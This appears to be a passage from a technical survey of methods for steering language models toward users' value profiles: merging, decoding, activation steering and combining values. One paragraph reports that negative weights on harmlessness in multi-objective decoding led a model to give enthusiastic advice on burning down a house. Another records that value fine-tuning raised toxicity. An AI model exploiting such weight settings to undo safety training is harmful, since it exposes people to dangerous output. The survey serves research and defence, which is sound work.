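| Best average of the specialists (29% security, 71% independence) | (2.43, −0.43) | −2.86 |
| Equal average of the Bone Soups models | (2, −0.58) | −2.60 |
| Best possible | (2, −0.60) | −2.60 |

Much of the loss comes from using the user's weights as the mixing proportions. A developer can recover that part by trying several proportions on sample questions, as Rame and colleagues recommend. The rest remains because the best model is not on the line between the specialists.

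Bone Soups moves the line by training each model on a skewed combination of rewards. With a skew of 0.7, one model trains on 0.7 security and 0.3 independence, and the other on the reverse. The developer then calculates the mixture of the two models that matches the user's weights. The woman's weights match the security-leaning model exactly, so she gets that model unmixed. Someone with weights of 0.6 for security and 0.4 for independence gets 75 percent of the security-leaning model and 25 percent of the other, because 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6.

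The method also counteracts dilution. If two models have moved equally far from their shared starting point in unrelated directions, their equal average is only 0.71 times as far from it, and an equal average of ten such models is only 0.32 times as far. Xie and colleagues therefore push the merged model 10 to 50 percent further from the starting point.

With Llama 2 7B, Bone Soups raised the hypervolume from 1.06 to 1.24 for helpfulness and harmlessness, from 1.12 to 1.24 for helpfulness and humour, and from 0.61 to 1.12 for two summary rewards. Lee and colleagues left out the extra push in their tests because the released code tunes it on data that overlaps with the training set. Bone Soups still beat plain averaging on all three of their pairs. For humour and helpfulness, for example, its hypervolume was 6.98, compared with 5.54 for plain averaging.

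They also found that the front collapsed at some skews, especially 0.6, which they say the original paper recommends. It may have collapsed at 0.6 because that skew requires weights far outside the range where averaging is known to work. To serve a user who cares only about security, a skew of 0.7 requires 1.75 times one model minus 0.75 times the other, while a skew of 0.6 requires three times one model minus twice the other.

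Tangent-space fine-tuning instead makes the straight-line assumption true. It replaces the model with a linear approximation around its starting point, so averaging the parameters also averages the outputs. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning* reports broader and smoother trade-offs between helpfulness and length, including some mixtures outside the range between the two specialists.

All these methods use the same proportions for every question. Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolutionary Soups* that the best proportions depend on what the user asks. On a summarization task, using the user's weights as the proportions lost up to 24.7 percent of the attainable score.

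Their system uses a small network to set how much each specialist contributes at each layer, based on the activations there. They keep a population of 20 such networks for two objectives, or 40 for three. In each round they combine and randomly alter the networks, test them on new questions, and keep those that add most to the hypervolume. A user's weights for the objectives then determine which network from the final population is used, so a slider would have at most 20 distinct settings for two objectives.

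Evolutionary Soups had the best average weighted reward of the adjustable methods on all three tasks, although separately trained models did better on assistant questions with three objectives. Much of its advantage disappeared when every layer had to combine the models in the same proportions. Weighting objectives equally could produce a compromise between them. When asked how to hack a computer network, the system gave practical advice when all the weight was on helpfulness and simply refused when all the weight was on safety. With equal weights, it refused but suggested legitimate resources on network security.

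### Adding adapters

If each specialist is a LoRA adapter, the developer can keep one copy of the original model and add the adapters' outputs in the user's proportions. LambdaMix uses the same sum but trains its adapters together. Training them separately lets the developer add an adapter for a new value without retraining the others, but the adapters have not been trained to work together.

The developer should add the adapters' outputs rather than average their thin tables. Suppose each table is a single number, and the two tables multiply to 2 × 3 = 6 for the security adapter and 4 × 1 = 4 for the independence adapter. An equal mixture should add half of each product, which gives 5, but averaging the tables first gives 3 × 2 = 6.

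Poole and Jahanbakhsh, who also trained their adapters separately, avoided much of the dilution problem by using only two at a time.

In *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, Li, Du and colleagues (2025) point out that adding single-objective adapters together tends to work worst when the objectives are weighted about equally. Their method, HoE, starts from existing single-objective models and compresses each one's difference from the original model into an adapter. It then builds extra adapters for intermediate weightings, strengthening changes that help every objective and suppressing those that conflict. Small networks called routers choose among the nearest adapters for each input. The developer trains only the routers but needs an existing model for each objective.

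Li and colleagues report that, in tests with 14 objectives and 200 weightings, HoE beat both Rewarded Soups and the probability mixing described below. But when Kong and colleagues tested all three methods on BeaverTails, the results fell along nearly the same curve. They ran HoE only once, so the disagreement may be due to chance or different settings.

### Mixing next-word probabilities

Shi and colleagues run all the models side by side and combine their predictions for each new token, instead of averaging parameters. They call this multi-objective decoding (MOD). It has a better theoretical basis than averaging parameters because it follows directly from the formula for the best model under the distance penalty.

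Write p₀ for the probability that the starting model gives an answer. Leaving out the rescaling, which is the same for every answer to a question, the formula gives the ideal security model and the ideal independence model these probabilities:

p₁ = p₀ × e^(r₁/β) and p₂ = p₀ × e^(r₂/β)

Now raise each probability to the power of the user's weight and multiply:

p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ = p₀^(w₁ + w₂) × e^((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)/β)

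Since the weights sum to one, the first factor on the right is p₀. The expression is then the formula for the best model trained on the weighted reward. A weighted geometric mean of the specialists therefore gives the same model as a new training run with the user's weights, if all the specialists had the same starting model and the same β, and training reached the optimum for each.

MOD applies this rule one token at a time. Suppose the next word in the woman's advice can only be "stay" or "resign", and the two objectives have equal weights.

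| Next word | Security model | Independence model | Geometric mean | Rescaled to sum to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| resign | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

With the woman's own weights, the probability of "stay" rises to 0.67. Shi and colleagues always pick the most probable token, so the advice would be to stay in both cases. It would switch to "resign" only if the weight on security fell below about 0.38. A slider could therefore change the recommendation at only one point in its range.

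Combining the models token by token is only an approximation, because the derivation applies to whole answers. Suppose each model is equally likely to open with "You should" or "Start on Saturdays". After "You should", the security model continues with "stay" 90 percent of the time, and the independence model continues with "resign" equally often.

| Answer | Security model | Independence model | Mixing whole answers | Mixing token by token |
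|---|---|---|---|---|
| You should stay | 45% | 5% | 18.75% | 25% |
| You should resign | 5% | 45% | 18.75% | 25% |
| Start on Saturdays | 50% | 50% | 62.5% | 50% |

The exact rule favours the compromise because it is likely under both models. The token-by-token rule chooses the opening words without accounting for where the models will later disagree. Computing the exact rule would mean considering every possible answer, which is impractical.

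In an experiment that weighted helpfulness, harmlessness and humour equally, MOD's total reward was 12.8 percent higher than that of Rewarded Soups. Xie and colleagues later found a smaller difference. On three pairs of objectives, they measured hypervolumes of 1.08, 1.09 and 0.62 for MOD, compared with 1.06, 1.12 and 0.61 for plain averaging.

MOD, though, can combine models whose parameters can't be averaged. Shi and colleagues used it to combine two 13-billion-parameter chat models with a 7-billion-parameter coding model. With 75 percent of the weight on the coding model, the mixture solved 45.1 percent of programming problems, compared with 41.7 percent for the coding model alone. It also scored 44 percent on a set of grade-school maths problems, up from 33 percent. With nearly equal weights, it solved only 22 percent of the programming problems, fewer than any of the three models alone.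 The derivation doesn't strictly cover these models because they didn't share a starting point.

The formula also accepts negative weights, which would let a user steer away from a value. This is risky when the value is harmlessness. With a weight of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, MOD gave enthusiastic advice on burning down a house, while the model made by averaging parameters just repeated one word. Anyone who can set the weights freely can use a safety-trained model to make answers more dangerous, so a developer should limit the range of allowed weights.

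### Memory, speed and requirements

The table compares what each approach would need for Schwartz's ten values.

| Method | What the developer trains | What runs for each new token | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups, Bone Soups | Ten models | One merged model | Same architecture and starting point |
| Added adapters | Ten adapters | One model and the adapters in use | Same original model |
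| MOD | Ten models | All ten models | Same vocabulary |

Ten full models with seven billion parameters each take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. MOD has to keep all ten loaded, though using adapters on a shared model reduces the memory. Averaging needs only the merged model at inference, but users who weight the objectives differently need different merged models. Adapters would probably be more practical for a company with thousands of profiles, because all users can share the original model.

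### Decoding without a model for each objective

Other methods leave the main model unchanged and use a separate scorer to guide the words it generates. PAD (2025) trains a single scorer that takes the user's preferences from a prompt. According to Li and colleagues, running PAD takes three times as much computation as running an ordinary model, regardless of the number of objectives. They put GenARM, another 2025 method, at more than one model's worth of computation for each objective, so ten values would require more than ten models' worth.

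*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) uses scorers to protect whichever objective is doing worst. The method, RMOD, needs a small scorer for each objective, trained to predict a finished answer's score from an unfinished one. The main model writes 16 possible continuations of 16 tokens each, and the scorers rate them all. RMOD then finds the objective weights that give the continuations the lowest overall score, picks the best continuation under those weights, and repeats this for the next 16 tokens.

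Suppose one continuation has predicted scores of 0.9 for security and 0.2 for independence, and another has 0.6 and 0.4. Equal weights favour the first, by 0.55 to 0.50. But independence has the lower score in both, so RMOD puts all the weight on it and picks the second.

The researchers tested RMOD with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on helpfulness and harmlessness. They scored each answer on both objectives and compared its lower score with the lower score of the unguided model's answer. With GPT-4o as judge, RMOD won 59.1 percent of the time, and the same kind of guidance with equal weights won 57.6 percent, so protecting the weaker objective added little. RMOD's lead was larger when the reward models did the scoring, but its predictors had been trained using those same reward models.

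Another test used up to ten values, rights and duties as objectives, including autonomy, compassion and the right to life. RMOD consistently did better than equal weighting on the lowest-scoring objective, but both methods did worse as the number of objectives grew.

RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, about ten times as long as the unguided model. Son and colleagues avoided this slowdown by fine-tuning the model on answers RMOD produced. The fine-tuned model ran at the original speed and won 57.9 percent of comparisons.

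RMOD sets its own weights, so it can't follow a value profile. It would keep raising independence in the woman's advice even though she puts security first. A developer could use RMOD for objectives that should never fall too low for any user, such as safety, and apply the profile with another method.

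## Steering a model through its internal activations

A developer can also change a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it writes, without changing its parameters. For every token, each layer of a language model receives a list of numbers, adds its own output to those numbers, and passes the list on. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each list holds 4,096 numbers. Activation steering relies on the assumption that a value such as caution corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of these lists, so that moving the activations along that direction makes an answer more cautious and moving them the opposite way makes it less so.

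To find the direction for security, the developer collects texts that express security and texts that don't, runs the model on all of them, and records the activations at one layer. The steering vector v is the average for the first group minus the average for the second. While the model writes an answer, the developer adds a multiple of v at that layer for every token:

h′ = h + αv

where h is the original list of numbers and α is the strength. A negative α steers away from the value.

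Suppose each list had only two numbers. If the security texts average (3, 1) and the other texts average (1, 2), then v = (2, −1). If the question about the bicycle workshop produces h = (1, 3) and α is 0.5, then

h′ = (1, 3) + 0.5 × (2, −1) = (2, 2.5)

The later layers now work from activations that look more like those of a security text. But the second number may also encode grammar or topic, so changing it can disturb those too.

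### Choosing the texts

The difference between the averages includes every difference between the two groups of texts, even those unrelated to the value. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, when they asked GPT-4o for texts that did and didn't express security. The texts that expressed security were full of words like "online", "digital" and "financial". Of the 25 most frequent words in each group, 22 were not in the other group's top 25. A vector made from these texts might make the model talk about passwords when a user asks about her job.

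Jin and colleagues then had GPT-4o write an opposite for each security text, keeping the setting, pronouns and sentence structure as similar as possible. This cut the number of unshared words from 22 to 8. They found that 100 such pairs per value were enough.

The texts can also come from the model being steered. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* gave models 26,334 opening messages from real chatbot conversations, once with a system message promoting a value and once without, and used GPT-4o-mini to sort the answers by whether they expressed that value. On Qwen 2.5 7B, vectors from the answers given with the system message raised scores on Schwartz's questionnaire by 2.44 points on a six-point scale, and vectors from the answers given without it raised them by 1.86. When the model answered in its own words and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 10, the gains were only 1.12 and 1.03.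 As a share of the scale, these gains were about a quarter as large, so the questionnaire again overstates the effect of steering.

The vectors from prompted answers were slightly stronger, but they made the writing more repetitive. When steered toward achievement with the prompted vector, the model kept using the words "achievement", "growth" and "goals", whereas its most frequent words with the unprompted vector were "work", "project" and "high". The prompted vectors also shared a component that had little to do with any particular value and made the model follow instructions more closely in general. Unprompted answers are probably the better source of vectors for natural-sounding advice, if the model produces enough of them that express the value.

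### Choosing the layer and the strength

Vectors tend to work best in the middle layers. Jin and colleagues steered every layer where a simple classifier could recognize the value more than 90 percent of the time, except the last five. Changing the last five made the text less fluent, perhaps because those layers mainly affect the wording. Poole and Jahanbakhsh steered Llama at layers 15 to 20 for one of the two values and layers 16 to 21 for the other.

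A larger α has a stronger effect but does more damage. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, questionnaire scores rose steadily with α while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell. The researchers chose the highest strength that lowered the MMLU score by less than five points. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tried different settings on 132 scenarios and chose the one with the best combination of value gain and logical quality, weighted equally. They measured value gain relative to the default answer, so values the model already expressed didn't count. Both rules involve a judgment about how much damage is acceptable, and a developer whose users also need help with other tasks, such as their taxes, might want a stricter limit.

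### Adapting the strength to each token

A fixed α pushes just as hard when the activations already express the value. Jin and colleagues' method, ConVA, instead calculates the smallest push that is needed. It uses a classifier that computes a score, w·h + b, from the activations and turns it into a probability that they express the value. The steering vector is w, scaled to a length of one. To raise the probability to a chosen level P₀, the push has to be

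(ln(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) − (w·h + b)) / |w|

If the probability is already above P₀, the push is zero. The table shows examples with P₀ at 90 percent and |w| at 5.

| Classifier score | Probability that the activations express security | Push |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0.84 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 95% | 0 |

A sentence praising life without a boss would get a strong push toward security, while one warning about losing a salary might get none.

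ConVA also has a gate, a second classifier that turns steering off when the question is unrelated to the value. Three people judged answers from Llama 2 7B, and the table shows the average of their judgments.

| Method | Answers that put the value first | Fluent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play prompt | 38% | 100% |
| Vector with fixed strength | 49% | 86% |
| ConVA | 83% | 100% |

One answer produced with a fixed strength recommended celebrating "traditional holays". ConVA clearly did better, but it also differs from the fixed vector in its training texts and in how many layers it changes, so the improvement can't be attributed to the adaptive strength alone. The prompt is also a weak baseline by current standards, since recent models readily prioritize a single value when told to.

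Jin and colleagues tested the gate on four MMLU subjects they considered unrelated to the values. The unsteered model answered 47.6 percent of the questions correctly. Steering without the gate lowered this to 27.2 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing, and adding the gate raised it to 45.5 percent. But the gate can't help when a question involves both a value and a calculation. If the woman asks whether she can afford the repayments on a workshop loan, the gate should leave steering on, and the model may get the arithmetic wrong.

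ConVA worked about as well even when the prompt told the model to act against the chosen value. This helps a developer who wants to stop users from overriding a value. But if the value comes from a user's own profile and she changes her mind, her new instructions may not override it, which is also a problem with a strictly obeyed system message. The app would therefore need a setting that turns the vector off.

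### Persona vectors and the circle of values

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply the same idea to character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait and automatically extracts the activations that go with it. The vector is again a difference between two averages. Developers can use it to monitor or change a trait, and can subtract it if fine-tuning has introduced a trait they don't want. Other researchers have made ten vectors for the Big Five personality traits, one for each end of each trait, and combined them by addition.

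Traits and values overlap. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, the vector for benevolence was more similar to the persona vectors for altruism and forgiveness than the vector for power was.

If vectors capture what values mean, vectors for values that are close together on Schwartz's circle should also point in similar directions. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian et al., 2026) tested this with 20 values and 200 pairs of answers per value. In the pretrained version of Qwen3.5-9B, the similarities between vectors computed as differences between average activations had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the positions on the circle. A variant that first separates the activations into simpler features reached 0.51. Vectors optimized directly to make the desired answers more probable had correlations of only 0.03 to 0.12, although they steered toward the target value about equally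 well.

The vectors that matched the circle better also had more predictable effects on other values. They tended to strengthen the target value's neighbours and weaken its opposites, so a developer can at least anticipate these side effects. The match was weaker in the instruction-tuned model, the kind people use for advice, where the correlation for the difference between averages was only 0.24.

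Jin and colleagues found that the vectors for security and self-direction pointed in similar directions in Llama 2, although the values are opposites. One possible reason is that all the vectors share a component, such as a general tendency to talk about values. Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of all the vectors before comparing them, which would remove a shared component, but Jin and colleagues did not. Adding the full security vector to steer a model would also add any shared component, so subtracting the average first may be worth trying.

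### When a vector pushes the wrong way

A steering vector can work on average and still move some answers in the wrong direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) measures how often this happens, using questions with two possible answers. It takes the model's raw score for the answer that shows the desired behaviour, subtracts the raw score for the other answer, and calculates the share of inputs on which steering lowers this difference.

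Suppose a security vector raises m by 3 on 70 questions and lowers it by 2 on another 30. A developer who reports only the average gain of 1.5 would miss that the vector lowers m on 30 percent of the questions.

Braun studied 36 kinds of behaviour in Llama 2 7B. Steering was more reliable when the differences between the paired activations pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations overlapped less along the vector. The wording of the training prompts mattered less. Seven types of prompt produced vectors with different directions, but the vectors performed similarly overall and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. If a vector for some value is unreliable, rewording the prompts will probably not fix it.

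Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for warning signs in six newer models and 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. They defined steerability as how much m rises, on average, for each unit of α. The best predictor was the signal-to-noise ratio:

|v|² / (total variance in the first group + total variance in the second group)

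In the two-number example, |v|² is 2² + 1² = 5. If each number has a variance of 1 within each group, the variances add up to 4 and the ratio is 1.25. If each variance is 4, the ratio falls to 0.31, because the groups overlap much more.

The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability and accounts for about 58 percent of the variation. In artificial data where the researchers knew the true direction of a feature, the ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely the vector matched that direction. A developer can calculate it from the training texts before generating any steered answers. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested only multiple-choice answers, so it's unknown whether the ratio also predicts fluency.

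It might seem to follow that the developer should steer along whichever direction separates the two groups best. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that this is a mistake. Suppose that, within each group, the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of only 0.25. If the two numbers vary independently, the best direction for telling the groups apart divides each part of v by its variance:

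(2 / 4, −1 / 0.25) = (0.5, −4)

This detector relies almost entirely on the second number because it is less noisy. But the groups differ more in the first number, and a push along the detector's direction would hardly change that number.

Sadeghi and Becker compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They set each direction's strength so that all the directions changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference between averages than the best direction for detection was. This casts some doubt on ConVA's use of a classifier's direction. However, Sadeghi and Becker calculated their detectors from a formula instead of training them and did not test Schwartz's values.

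### Damage to fluency and other abilities

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026), the broadest test of side effects so far, suggests that prompting is hard to beat. It compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, measuring how clearly the answers expressed a requested concept and how each method affected fluency, relevance, knowledge, maths, safety, bias and truthfulness. The table shows some of the results for the smaller, two-billion-parameter model. All scores are on scales from 0 to 2.

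| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance to the question | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA adapter | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Trained vectors with adaptive strength (A-PSR) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference between averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Steering with the plain difference between averages had a third of the prompt's effect and did far more damage. A-PSR expressed the concept most strongly, but its answers were less relevant. On either model, any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt also did more damage on average across the full set of side effects.

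The concepts came from a list of features found inside Gemma models, and many are narrower than a Schwartz value. Still, Poole and Jahanbakhsh also found that prompting did better than activation steering alone. The Gemma models date from 2024, and newer models follow prompts better, so prompting may now have a larger lead.

Damage can also increase when the user writes in a different language from the texts used to make the vector. Yang and colleagues tested vectors made from English texts on questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For vectors computed as the difference between averages, the gain in expressing the concept stayed at 0.31, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* also found that English vectors still worked in other languages. A test that scores only the value could easily miss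 losses of relevance and fluency.

### Limiting the damage

In Yang and colleagues' tests, methods that trained the vector on examples of the desired answers generally had better trade-offs than methods that calculated a direction from averages. A-PSR learns both a direction and a rule for varying the strength from token to token. But it needs more data, whereas the difference between averages kept much of its modest effect with only a few examples.

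Another approach, spherical steering, rotates the activations toward the target direction without changing their length, which is meant to keep them within the range the model normally works with. But this method is also training-free, and training-free methods generally did worse in Yang and colleagues' comparison, so preserving the length isn't enough by itself.

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits how much steering changes the model's choice of words. The method adds a vector to the model's activations just before the model gives each possible next word a raw score. It penalizes the vector by half the variance of the resulting score changes, weighted by each word's original probability. Suppose the next word is equally likely to be "stay" or "resign". Raising both scores by 2 leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the penalty is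 zero. Raising "stay" by 1 and lowering "resign" by 1 makes "stay" much more likely, and the penalty is 0.5. A penalty based only on the vector's length would not distinguish between these cases.

One method searches for steering vectors that raise a reward while keeping a penalty low. In tests on four models and two tasks, human preferences and programming, it found the highest-scoring answers on average in six of seven settings. Its answers were about as varied and coherent as those from best-of-N sampling. But it optimizes new vectors for every question and generates as many answers as best-of-N does, so it loses the computational savings that make activation steering attractive.

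### When activation steering is worth the trouble

Activation steering requires access to the model's internals, which rules out models available only through an online service. With an open model, a developer should probably try a prompt first and add a vector if the prompt doesn't change the advice enough. The combination helped Llama much more than Qwen in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiments, so the developer needs to test it on the model they plan to use.

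Serving many users takes very little storage. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors for one value at seven layers contain 28,672 numbers, while one of the adapters that Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained contains about 13.6 million. All users can share the same vectors, so the app only has to store how strongly to apply each one for each user.

The most useful feature for value profiles is that the developer can set the strength to any level. Poole and Jahanbakhsh, however, applied every selected vector at the same strength, so a user who scores +1.4 on security got the same push as one who scores +0.4. Making α proportional to the score would be a natural next step, but the same α can have different effects for different values. The developer would first have to measure, on sample questions, how much each value's intensity rises with α and at what α the answers start to deteriorate.

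## Steering toward several values at once

A real profile ranks ten or nineteen values, and no answer can serve them all. For example, the woman with the bicycle workshop can't both keep her salary and give it up. *PICACO* (2025), which steers models through their prompts, considers it implausible for one response to embody all ten Schwartz values, so it tests combinations of four, based on existing cultures and philosophies.

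### Predicting which values will combine

Schwartz's circle can be used to make a first guess about which values a model can be steered toward at once. Suppose the ten values are evenly spaced, 36 degrees apart, and that steering toward one value by one point changes each other value by the cosine of the angle between the two. Abootorabi and colleagues use the same cosine to define how similar two values should be. The table applies this rule to four pairs, with a target of +2 or −2 for each value.

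| Pair | Angle | Cosine | Each value's change, both at +2 | Each value's change, both at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence and universalism | 36° | 0.81 | +3.6 | −3.6 |
| Self-direction and stimulation | 36° | 0.81 | +3.6 | −3.6 |
| Conformity and hedonism | 144° | −0.81 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Power and universalism | 180° | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Values next to each other on the circle should reinforce each other, and opposing values should cancel out. Some evidence supports this. When *Value Portrait* (2025) steered GPT-4o toward power, its universalism score fell by 1.10 and its achievement score rose by 0.49. But the rule can't be strict, because people write things that reconcile opposing values, such as advice to run the workshop on Saturdays. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), which uses the circle to detect values in text, therefore makes opposing labels less likely to appear together but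 still allows the combination.

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, found that Schwartz's theory was a poor guide to how steering changed the values of two small models. They steered the models with role descriptions or by amplifying internal features, and used questionnaire answers to infer which values affected which others. They compared the resulting graph with one that GPT-4o drew from Schwartz's theory. With role descriptions on Gemma 2B, 69 percent of the changes predicted by the learned graph occurred, compared with 51 percent for the theory-based one. Values that the theory-based graph predicted would stay the same changed 60 percent of the time, more often than those it predicted would change. This pattern held for both models and both steering methods.

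This was a harsh test of the theory because the 17 values included some that aren't on Schwartz's circle, such as social cynicism, and the researchers counted any change, whatever its size or direction. Still, a developer should use the circle to decide which pairs of values to worry about and then measure what the model does.

### Two targets and five targets

Kim and colleagues tested targets that combine several values by giving each value in the prompt one of their four levels, −2 (strongly rejects), −1, +1 or +2 (strongly values). They again measured the gain over the default answer.

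When the two values were similar, their gains approximately added up, and changing the targets from (2, 1) to (1, 2) shifted the balance toward the second value. With opposed values, the models tended to favour one at the expense of the other. When the prompt rejected both conformity and hedonism, conformity dominated, with one score dropping markedly while the other fell less or even rose slightly.

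The cosine rule predicts that both scores would barely move, but the model often has to recommend one option over another. Suppose someone asks whether to skip a family dinner for a concert. Rejecting conformity favours the concert, and rejecting hedonism favours the dinner. Whichever the model recommends, it follows one instruction and appears to ignore the other.

Kim and colleagues also steered toward a value through its components, for example by asking for caring and dependability instead of benevolence. The table shows the measured intensity of the target value, from −10 to +10.

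| Target value | Components in the prompt | Negative target: direct | Negative target: components | Positive target: direct | Positive target: components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Caring, dependability | −3.3 | −3.7 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Conformity | Following rules, not upsetting others | 4.7 | −1.7 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| Face | Power, security | 5.1 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Humility | Conformity, benevolence | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 5.9 |

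The two methods usually gave similar results, but conformity was an exception. Models told to reject conformity still scored 4.7 on it, while models told to reject its two components scored −1.7. If naming a value has little effect, a developer can try naming its components.

Kim and colleagues steered five values at once, assigning them the targets +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2 in different orders. The value at +2 largely determined the result. Negative targets mostly weakened a value without reversing it. Values that conflicted mildly with the one at +2 could fall even when their own target was positive, as conformity did when universalism was at +2.

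One of their profiles puts pleasure at +2, achievement and power at +1, self-direction at −1 and stimulation at −2. Given this profile, the models had to decide whether to give a large sum to charity or keep it for a luxury. All six models whose answers they print chose the luxury, mainly for the pleasure it would bring. A prompt about pleasure alone would probably have produced the same recommendation, so the other four values affected little besides the reasons. Qwen3-32B wrote that it "slightly" rejected challenges, although the profile said "strongly".

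### Universalism at +2 with benevolence at −2

This unusual but coherent combination describes someone who cares about humanity but not about the people around them. Mrs Jellyby in Dickens's *Bleak House*, for example, neglects her own children while she organizes a settlement in Africa. A model that followed the profile exactly might recommend donating to a famine appeal and refusing a loan to a brother.

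In the tests by Kim and colleagues, universalism generally prevailed and benevolence moved back toward neutral. The cosine rule would instead predict that both end up near zero, because universalism would gain 2 and lose 1.6, while benevolence would lose 2 and gain 1.6. The positive target must therefore have had a stronger effect than the negative one.

The models' answers to the charity question suggest why the two targets conflict. In this version, the prompt specified only that the person strongly rejects the well-being of those close to them. Charity mostly helps strangers, so that instruction alone shouldn't settle the question, but seven of the ten models kept the luxury. Grok 4's justification was that someone who rejects the people closest to them has no reason to help strangers. The seven answers seem to treat indifference to friends as indifference to everyone, which contradicts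 universalism at +2. This is only one question, chosen as an illustration.

Few users need a target of −2, since a low questionnaire score seldom means that the user opposes the value. But a user who puts strangers well ahead of family might still get advice meant for someone who is kind to everybody.

### Adding vectors and adapters

Kim and colleagues' combined tests used prompts. They also tried persona vectors on Qwen3-32B, but these gave only limited control even over single values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did combine vectors, by adding them:

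h′ = h + α(v₁ + v₂)

Suppose each vector has length 1. If v₁ and v₂ point in opposite directions, their sum is zero and the activations don't change. If they are 60 degrees apart, each value gets a push of 1.5, because each vector also contributes half its length in the other's direction. If they are perpendicular, each value gets a push of 1, but the total change to the activations grows as vectors are added. With five perpendicular vectors, the total change is √5 (about 2.24) times as large as with one, and larger changes are more likely to damage the text. Scaling the sum back to length 1 reduces each value's push to about 0.45.

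Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that with more than two vectors, each one's effect tended to weaken and the answers were more likely to become incoherent, so they used at most two. They warn that values in tension may partly cancel out when vectors or adapters are added together. Their selection rule doesn't prevent this, because a user who scores high on both security and freedom of action could get both vectors for a question about resigning.

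Research on combining steering vectors for attributes other than values has had mixed results. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that some earlier studies of adding vectors found destructive interference, others found mild success, and none isolated the cause. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) jointly trains gates that adjust each vector to the context and to the other vectors. This preserved more general knowledge than adding the vectors at a constant strength. Joint training makes sense for values too, but the developer would have to repeat it whenever they add a value.

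### A few values or the whole profile

These results favour steering by a few relevant values. Longer lists let the strongest value dominate, and adding more vectors together dilutes each one. Steering toward one value also tends to move the model toward neighbouring values, so a short list covers more of the profile than the values it names. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system relies on this effect.

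The shortcut fails for people whose priorities don't follow the circle. If a prompt names only universalism, the model will probably add benevolence, which is wrong for Mrs Jellyby. A developer could name the two most relevant values and note any relevant neighbouring value that the user ranks unusually low.

### Harms linked to particular values

A model that takes on a value can also change in ways unrelated to advice. In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B on 154 value profiles. Fourteen were extreme, with one value or one group of values rated 6 and everything else rated 1. The other 140 came from respondents to the European Social Survey, grouped by the extreme profile they most resembled, with ten in each group. The model learned to write arguments that fit the profile and to predict how far it would agree with statements about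 values.

The researchers then had the models complete 3,000 sentence openings that tend to invite toxic text and 17,700 that describe members of disfavoured groups.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Toxicity probability | Negative about the group |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 17.0% | 7.6% |
| Values described in the prompt | 17.7% | 16.3% |
| Trained on a value profile (average of 154) | 30.9% | 18.5% |
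| Trained on Alpaca instructions | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| Trained to summarize dialogues | 17.6% | 22.4% |

Training on values nearly doubled toxicity, while describing them in a prompt hardly changed it. The training arguments weren't toxic, since only five of more than 8,000 samples scored above 50 percent on a toxicity classifier. Negative text also increased, but this effect is less specific to values because every kind of fine-tuning in the table produced it.

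Choi and colleagues gave the models 1,030 harmful instructions and compared the share of harmful answers with the strength of each trained value. Hedonism was associated with more harmful answers about sexual content and physical harm. Power was associated with more hate speech and discrimination, but less deception, terrorism and violation of privacy. Achievement was associated with less hate speech and sexual content.

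The researchers explain these patterns with studies of people, for example by linking hedonism to delinquency. Some of the patterns may come from the training data instead. The researchers note that arguments labelled with power often call for preventing violence, which could explain why power reduced some harms. Universalism was associated with more deception, which is hard to explain as a human trait.

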